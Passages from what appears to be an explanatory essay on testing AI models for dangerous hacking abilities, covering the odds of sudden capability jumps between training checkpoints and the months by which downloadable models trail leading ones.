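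A testing schedule cannot give advance warning of a capability jump that is both sharp and random. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous ability in each of 50 checkpoint intervals, it has a 64 per cent chance of acquiring the ability by the end of training. Testing every checkpoint limits how long the ability goes unnoticed, but the safeguards have to be in place before training starts. Developers would also have to test every finished model, because a harmless result from one training run is weak evidence about another run with the same settings. OpenAI's evaluation before internal use helps here, though the ability may already have been present during training.

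Real abilities may not fit neatly into one of these categories. For hacking, the evidence so far fits fast growth at a changing pace better than a single jump, but Zero Energy leaves some doubt. A cautious developer would plan for smooth growth, with wide margins for measurement error and software improvements. It would also keep basic safeguards in place throughout training in case of a random jump.

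Organizations that might be attacked also need time to prepare. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited AISI reporting that models anyone can download lag four to six months behind the leading ones. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems. If it starts only when a leading company's model can break into them, downloadable models with the same ability will arrive six to eight months before it finishes.
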